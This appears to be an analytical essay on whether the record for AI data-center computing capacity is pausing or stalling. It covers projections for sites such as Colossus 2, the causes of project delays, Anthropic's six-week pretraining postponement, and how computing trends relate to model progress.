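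Even the repeated slip is a slowdown rather than a stall. Growth would fall to 10% a year only if each doubling took more than seven years.

Small delays are also hard to detect. Cottier expects Epoch's dates for record-holding sites to be within three months of the truth 80% of the time, so a three-month delay at one site could be a measurement error. Cottier's best estimate is that record computing capacity grew 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months, but simulations that randomly varied the data gave rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. If doubling took ten months instead of seven, capacity would grow 2.3 times a year, which is still within that range, so the slowdown could go unnoticed for some time.

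Estimates of the growth rate have so far risen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months and their power every year. Epoch's 2026 figures are seven and ten months, although they cover a more recent period and count whole data centers.

### The pause expected before late 2027

In June 2026 Cottier expected that no data center would have meaningfully more computing capacity than Elon Musk's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the record would then return to its trend. The table below shows Epoch's projections from that month, in millions of H100-equivalents. The trend column extends Epoch's fitted line, which grows by a factor of 3.3 each year.

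| Date | Largest site | Capacity | Trend | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2 months ahead |
| 30 September 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 13 months behind |
| 1 October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7 months behind |
| 15 November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3 months behind |
| 1 January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 | 5.3 | 4 months behind |

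By the end of September 2027, the record would have stood for 15 months. The longest earlier gap between records was five and a half months, so many people would probably announce a stall. Three months later, the record would have more than tripled, bringing it close to its earlier trend.

The industry's total computing capacity would also have kept growing during the pause, as several firms caught up with the leader without setting a record. The same projections had Prometheus, Cedar Rapids and Stargate's Abilene campus each reaching about a million H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026. The combined capacity of those three sites and Colossus 2 would have grown from about 1.8 million in late May to 4.1 million.

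More recent figures make the pause less certain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus first with 1,037 MW of IT power and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW. On 6 December, Musk wrote that the site's IT power would double in about 30 days, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. Doubling would bring it to about 2.5 GW. If the added chips are like those already there, the site would probably pass 2 million H100-equivalents in January 2027, about nine months before Epoch expected Google to reach that level.

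There are good reasons to wait for evidence. Epoch's November ranking projected that Colossus 2 would reach a final size of only 1,531 MW in 2027. Musk had already called the site a gigawatt cluster in January 2026, when it seemed to have cooling for about 350 MW. His new claim is easy to check, because another 1.2 GW of computers would need many more chillers. SpaceX, which now owns the site, plans to build 10 GW in 2027 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. Program totals like this have been unreliable, but a quarter of the 10 GW at one site would be enough to end the pause.

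If Colossus 2 doesn't double, the next evidence will be whether buildings at three other sites get their roofs on time. Epoch usually allows 150 days after roofing, so the buildings that are supposed to bring Goodnight to 2 million H100-equivalents by October 2027 need roofs by early May, those at Cedar Rapids by mid-June and those at Hyperion by early August. Hyperion's January 2028 date did not change between Epoch's November 2025 and June 2026 projections, which is mildly encouraging.

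A new record in late 2027, followed by further doublings at about the old pace, would confirm that this was only a pause. A missed October date alone would not show a stall. If the largest site at the end of 2028 still had less than twice the 1.1 million H100-equivalents projected for July 2026, the record would have grown by less than a third a year for two and a half years. If chip sales had also flattened and firms were starting construction on few large sites, it would be reasonable to say that growth in AI computing had stalled. If chip sales were still rising quickly, firms would be spreading their chips over more sites.

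### Why a project is late

Two projects can be equally late for reasons with very different implications:

| Cause | What outsiders might see | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | Redesigns, canceled versions, distant figures that keep retreating | Everyone who uses the same method |
| Supply | Rising prices, long order books, finished buildings without power or chips | Everyone who needs the same part |
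| Money | Canceled orders, failed loans, work stopped halfway | Weaker firms first |
| Demand | Empty data centers, falling prices for computing | Most builders |
| Choice | A stated policy, with money and parts still available | One firm, unless others follow |

Of the causes of delay, a technical limit is the most likely to end a trend, as heat ended the rise in clock speeds. Supply problems usually ease once manufacturers expand, but until then they can slow the whole industry.

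*Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, October 2026) counted more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction at 40 campuses, all due in 2027. Most were more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed that about 25 GW would be built in 2027, while SemiAnalysis forecast 43 GW. If the count is right and those campuses open on time, Gerstner's guess leaves only about 1 GW for hundreds of other sites. But *Datacenters 2027* also warns that the shortage could move from data centers to chips, in which case computing could grow more slowly than the construction suggests even if the buildings open on schedule.

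The evidence on whether financing will limit growth is mixed. Epoch AI reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, growth depends more on lenders and investors, who can change their minds faster than turbine makers can expand production. In August, however, Epoch concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Demand looked even less likely to be one, with few data center vacancies in the main American markets.

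In November 2026, Anthropic chose to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. No incident had prompted the decision.

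A firm with a technical problem might also prefer to call its delay a choice, so the explanation needs checking. Anthropic's explanation is credible partly because its CEO, Amodei, had already called for slower AI development in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

A six-week delay puts a quantity that doubles every ten months behind its trend by a factor of only about 1.1. The delay also didn't stop any data center from being built, so it is not evidence about growth in computing capacity. It might have a longer effect on Anthropic's models. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could slow progress as well as postpone one model.

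When one firm chooses to delay a project, the industry usually doesn't stall, because rivals carry on. Amodei's proposed legislation would change this by setting speed limits on AI that improves itself and rules for pacing the most advanced models. If such rules bound every leading firm, a trend could stall without a technical barrier, a shortage or weak demand.

### What a stall in computing would not show

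Even a real stall in data-center growth would not show that AI models had stopped improving. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

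That is a small amount of work for the largest sites. At 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 would have a peak speed of about 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> 8-bit operations a second. A training run using 35% of that would finish 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a day and a half. The record holder of September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, would need about 17 days. The size of the largest site did not limit those models, and a 15-month pause in the record would not have prevented them.

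Other measures of progress can also change speed independently of the computing record for data centers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict text from the company's own codebase. The error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the computing record grew at an annual rate of about 3.1 times, close to its usual pace, so nobody could have inferred the acceleration from it. However, this is one company's test on one kind of text, and the newest models may have used sites that opened earlier.

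Computing still matters for finding better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because experiments require it. Some algorithms also help more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. If training runs stopped growing, these gains would shrink too. A long stall in computing would therefore probably slow model progress, but later and by less than the fall in computing growth alone would suggest.

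### Likely false alarms and misses

Lists of planned sites tend to make growth look stalled in the distant future. The largest site in Epoch's November ranking is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Growth to that level from 1,246 MW in late November 2026 implies a doubling time of about 20 months, twice the recent figure. But Epoch includes a planned site only after construction has started, and the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, so some sites that will open in mid-2028 may not be on the list yet.

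Total computing capacity could produce another false alarm. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The total is mostly accumulated sales, so if sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow toward the same rate. A reader who watched only the total might mistake that slowdown for the start of a stall.

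A project can also look late because a roadmap has changed its definition of "operational." Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when its computers come online. If a roadmap switches from the first definition to the second between editions, the project will seem delayed even if construction stayed on schedule.

In 2001, a check for undemonstrated steps would have rightly flagged clock speed, but it would also have wrongly flagged lithography, because immersion lithography was not yet on the list of successors.

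The procedure is more likely to miss a stall that begins with money or demand. Construction visible today reflects decisions made a year or two ago, so roofs and chillers could keep appearing well after firms had stopped ordering new sites. New land clearing and chip orders would fall first. Total capacity would show the stall even later. If chip sales levelled off, total capacity would still roughly double over the following year.
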